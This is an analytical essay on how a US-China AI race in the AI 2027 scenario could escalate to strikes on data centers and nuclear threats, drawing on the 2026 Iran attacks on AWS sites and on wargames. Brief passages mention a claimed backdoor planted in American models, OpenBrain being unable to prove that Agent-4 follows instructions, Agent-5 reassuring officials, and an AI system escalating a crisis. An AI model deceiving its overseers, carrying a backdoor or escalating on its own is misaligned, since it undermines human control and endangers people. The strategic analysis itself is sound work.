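Delaney points out that many of China's past "final warnings" came to little, so American leaders might think a new ultimatum was a bluff. China could show it was serious by raising the pressure gradually. But in the race ending, only about two months pass between the October vote and superintelligence, so China would have little time to see whether one step had worked before taking the next.

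Delaney also mentions a nonviolent threat, in which China could claim, truthfully or not, to have hidden a backdoor in American models during their training. If the Pentagon couldn't rule this out, it might hesitate to use the models in weapons, which would make it harder for the United States to turn its lead into military power. The claim would probably have less effect in the race ending, where officials trust Agent-5, which would try to reassure them.

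A blockade would come too late to deprive OpenBrain of many chips, but it could still put economic pressure on Washington. By late 2027 looser export controls wouldn't help DeepCent in time, so China would do better to demand a pause in American AI development. The Americans might accept this more readily if China paused too. Delaney argues that a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI.

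Washington could negotiate a halt without appearing defeated by announcing that it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns, and the evidence against Agent-4 would make that easy to believe. China would still worry about what the United States might do later. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AIs never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any new AI without the same rule. This could bind future presidents more tightly than a treaty. However, China would need proof that the AIs followed the rule, and OpenBrain's own researchers can't prove that Agent-4 follows its instructions.

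Delaney notes that attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the concern that leaders who grasped the importance of advanced AI during a war would attack chip plants and assassinate researchers, leaving little room for safety research or agreements. Enough sabotage by both sides might also delay AI significantly.

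Russia could join in by sabotaging American AI, or it could keep American forces busy in Europe, as in *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*. But an invasion of Taiwan need not become a wider war. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, American leaders posture and then stay out, partly because imports from Taiwan have fallen so far that many of those leaders care little about the island. That would be harder to believe in AI 2027, where Taiwan still makes most American AI chips.

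Dean's Americans surrender only after their last threat fails. Bayesian Investor's *An Optimistic Scenario for Taiwan* (2025) describes a gentler outcome, in which superintelligent AIs persuade most countries, including China, to adopt a new form of government. Taiwan's democracy then stops threatening Beijing's legitimacy, which removes the reason for the dispute. The author says this scenario is probably too optimistic. It also takes most of a decade, so it would do little to resolve a crisis that lasts weeks.

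### Strikes on the CDZ and on American data centers

The obvious target for the Pentagon's strike plan of August 2027 would be the CDZ, which by then contains 60 percent of China's compute, according to the AI Futures Project. DeepCent uses another 15 percent at other sites for less important work, so the CDZ holds four-fifths of the company's compute (60 ÷ 75).

| Situation | DeepCent's share of world compute | OpenBrain's advantage |
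|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 7.5% | 2.7 times |
| After the CDZ's destruction | 1.5% | 13 times |
| After DeepCent takes over all China's remaining chips | 4% | 5 times |

If a strike on the CDZ destroyed DeepCent's model, the company could restore it from a backup, because the weights would fit on a few hard drives, but it couldn't replace its researchers that way. China plans to move them to secure housing in the zone, so the strike might also kill many of the people who could rebuild the project.

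OpenBrain's data centers are spread across the United States, but fiber-optic cables worth billions of dollars let them work almost as if they were next door to each other. If OpenBrain had ten equal sites, China would have to destroy eight to do as much damage as the United States could do by attacking the CDZ. Cutting the cables would be easier and would disrupt any training run that used several sites, but each site could still run smaller experiments.

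Geography adds to the imbalance. Tianwan is on China's coast, within range of conventional cruise missiles from American submarines and bombers. The Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland are mainly built for nuclear warheads, and American officers who detected one couldn't be sure whether it was carrying one. Smuggled drones or hired saboteurs would be safer for China, but they would have to reach many sites at once. China might instead retaliate against American bases in Asia or TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which are much closer.

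The nuclear power plant makes a strike on the CDZ even more dangerous. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the plant would still need electricity for cooling. Missiles aimed only at the data center could cut the plant's outside power lines or damage its backup generators. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out both, and three reactors melted down.

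A strike wouldn't necessarily release radiation. Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant has repeatedly lost outside power during the war with Russia without a major release. However, its operators stopped generating power in the war's first year, which gave the fuel time to cool. The reactors at Tianwan would be running at high power to supply the CDZ, so their operators would have much less time to restore cooling.

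A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on military targets near nuclear power plants when the attacks could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. It also asks countries to avoid putting military targets beside such plants. China has joined the agreement, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. To keep sabotage limited, Delaney advises building data centers in remote places, away from critical infrastructure. The CDZ is at a nuclear power plant, which is nearly the opposite. Its location might discourage an American president from attacking, but an attack could do far more harm than he intended.

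China might treat a radioactive release as a nuclear attack. Its policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expresses doubt that anyone knows whether the policy would hold during a war, or whether the United States could bomb the mainland without starting a nuclear war. A strike on the CDZ would test that policy especially severely, since Beijing might see it as the start of an attempt to overthrow the government.

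China could also use nuclear weapons to get around the difficulty of attacking America's scattered data centers. Delaney thinks that if China tried to explode several high above the country, the United States probably couldn't intercept them all, and that the electromagnetic pulse could set American AI back by years. The best-known test of this effect, in 1962, damaged streetlights in Hawaii, but nobody has tried it on a modern power grid. The pulse would also threaten the power supply of hospitals and waterworks. American commanders would see nuclear missiles coming before they knew where those missiles would explode, and might retaliate as if cities were the target.

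### Data centers in the 2026 Iran war

Military strikes on data centers have already happened. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and fire suppression systems caused water damage. Amazon's local network could survive losing one of its three zones in the UAE, but the attack disabled two. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions.

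Iran hit Amazon's Bahrain site again in April. On July 21 it used cruise missiles and claimed to have destroyed the company's central data infrastructure there (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Iran accused Amazon of serving American military intelligence and, according to Williams (2026) in *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, also presented the strike as a response to American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin.

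The United States responded to Iran's campaign by attacking an Iranian data center. By early August, the two countries had attacked at least five data centers in the region, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran had also published a list of 29 technology targets, including sites belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Some of the damage was permanent. In September, Amazon announced that it couldn't recover data held only in one of its UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that the UAE was by then revising its plans for AI data centers.

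These attacks are good evidence that drones and missiles can keep ordinary data centers out of action for months. An insurance executive quoted by Egypt Independent described data centers as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and said there are few good ways to harden them against bombs. The attacks also show that having several sites helps only if the enemy can't hit enough of them at once. OpenBrain's sites would be much farther apart than Amazon's and much farther from the attacker.

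The Iran war is weaker evidence about how China or the United States would respond, because Iran and the United States were already fighting, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and most of the damaged sites were in other countries. But the attacks have made data centers a more familiar military target. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) links the attacks to US military use of the sites. By late 2027 OpenBrain works closely with the US government, so China could make the same argument about OpenBrain's data centers. Delaney's view that such strikes are far outside the accepted rules is less true than it was before the war.

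### Two crisis exercises

*Red Kraken*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an exercise that the Washington think tank ran for members of two House committees on July 21, 2026. The scenario begins in summer 2027, when huge Chinese military drills effectively quarantine Taiwan. American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to send forces. A bipartisan group of members played Washington. Beijing was played by an AI agent also called Red Kraken, which was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations.

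Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were conventional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved the software and AI systems that increasingly run transport. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The game had three moves:

| Move | American defense | Red Kraken's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread across old and new targets | West Coast ports, disrupted for three to five days |
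| 2 | Protected major transport hubs, but not key commercial services | Ports again, plus logistics software and IT companies |
| 3 | Still spread widely | Data and AI tools used to plan and route shipments |

Red Kraken used cyberattacks to delay American forces and create doubt about what China was planning. A few days of disruption at the ports could help China complete a quarantine before Washington had decided what to do. This supports the idea that Beijing would try something milder than an invasion.

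The scoring may have exaggerated the attacker's advantage. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the Americans put two on each of the ten targets. Red Kraken would need five tokens to win a target, so it could win four. Under such a rule, a defender who has to protect everything will always lose something, especially if the attacker goes second, as Red Kraken did in the first move.

The exercise also can't show how likely a war would be. The US moves were defensive, so the published results don't include American retaliation or China's response to it. None of the ten targets was an AI data center. CSIS recommends that future games vary the warning time, the order of attacks and the risk of escalation. Those changes would make the games much more useful for judging AI 2027.

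The Hoover Institution at Stanford, where Jacquelyn Schneider directs wargaming, has studied how AI itself might cause escalation. A journalist describes one of its games in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. In fall 2025, congressional staffers and China specialists met in Washington to play senior Chinese military leaders in a Taiwan crisis set in May 2026. An AI-enabled defensive system helped push the crisis out of control, and the game reached the brink of all-out war.

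This danger differs from a deliberate strike because a machine's action can force leaders to respond to an attack that nobody chose to make. AI 2027's race ending creates similar conditions when American commanders agree to take humans out of the loop. In Dean's story, a treaty bans this, but neither government complies with it.

Schneider also helped run an earlier experiment in which 214 national security experts played in teams in a fictional US–China crisis, and AI models were given the same choices. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but could be more aggressive and varied significantly with changes in the scenario. These models are now outdated, so the comparison may not hold for newer ones, but it is still a reason to be careful about treating Red Kraken as a stand-in for Beijing.

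Games like these can expose weak points and possible misunderstandings, and repeating them with different rules can show how the rules affect players' choices. Like the games behind AI 2027, they are weak evidence of how often real governments would go to war, because the players know that nobody will die and the organizers choose the crisis.

### Whether AI could make nuclear threats empty

In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, Dean makes an ambitious case that China's superintelligence could defend the country against American missiles without finding every American submarine. It starts with nearly a billion robots, which double China's compute, robots and drones about once a month. Six months at that rate would multiply them 64-fold. A country with that much industry could perhaps build enough interceptors to protect its whole territory before its rival caught up, even if each interceptor was unreliable.

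The best argument against this comes from one reader's reply to the story. Like Fearon, the reader notes that interceptors can't stop a smuggled nuclear weapon. The leader would also have to block every other kind of attack, including biological weapons. In Dean's story, the United States is only four months behind and has AIs that could help it design such weapons. By threatening to use them, it could gain time to finish its own superintelligence. The reader compares this to the 1994 crisis, when North Korean artillery aimed at Seoul helped deter the United States from attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities, and North Korea later built the bomb.

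Delaney reaches a similar conclusion about attempts to disable nuclear weapons before launch. Tiny drones might block missile launchers with small explosions, but they would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads. If China launched 500 warheads and US interceptors stopped 99 percent, five would still get through.

Delaney also distinguishes between being able to defeat a rival and being able to do it with almost no losses. The United States might be sure of winning a war against China and still expect to lose several cities. A Chinese nuclear threat would then remain frightening, especially if the President had never seen the defenses work against a real attack. Nuclear threats would become empty only if the United States trusted its AI's assurance of near-perfect protection.

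The reader's argument is stronger for 2027. In AI 2027's race ending, robot production doesn't reach a million a month until mid-2028. Growing from one million robots to the billion China has in Dean's story takes about ten doublings, so even if the number doubled every month, as Dean assumes, the United States wouldn't match that force until about the spring of 2029. China's nuclear threats should therefore still carry weight when its leaders consider war in December 2027. They could also watch much of the buildup by satellite, and would have to decide whether to make a deal before it was finished.
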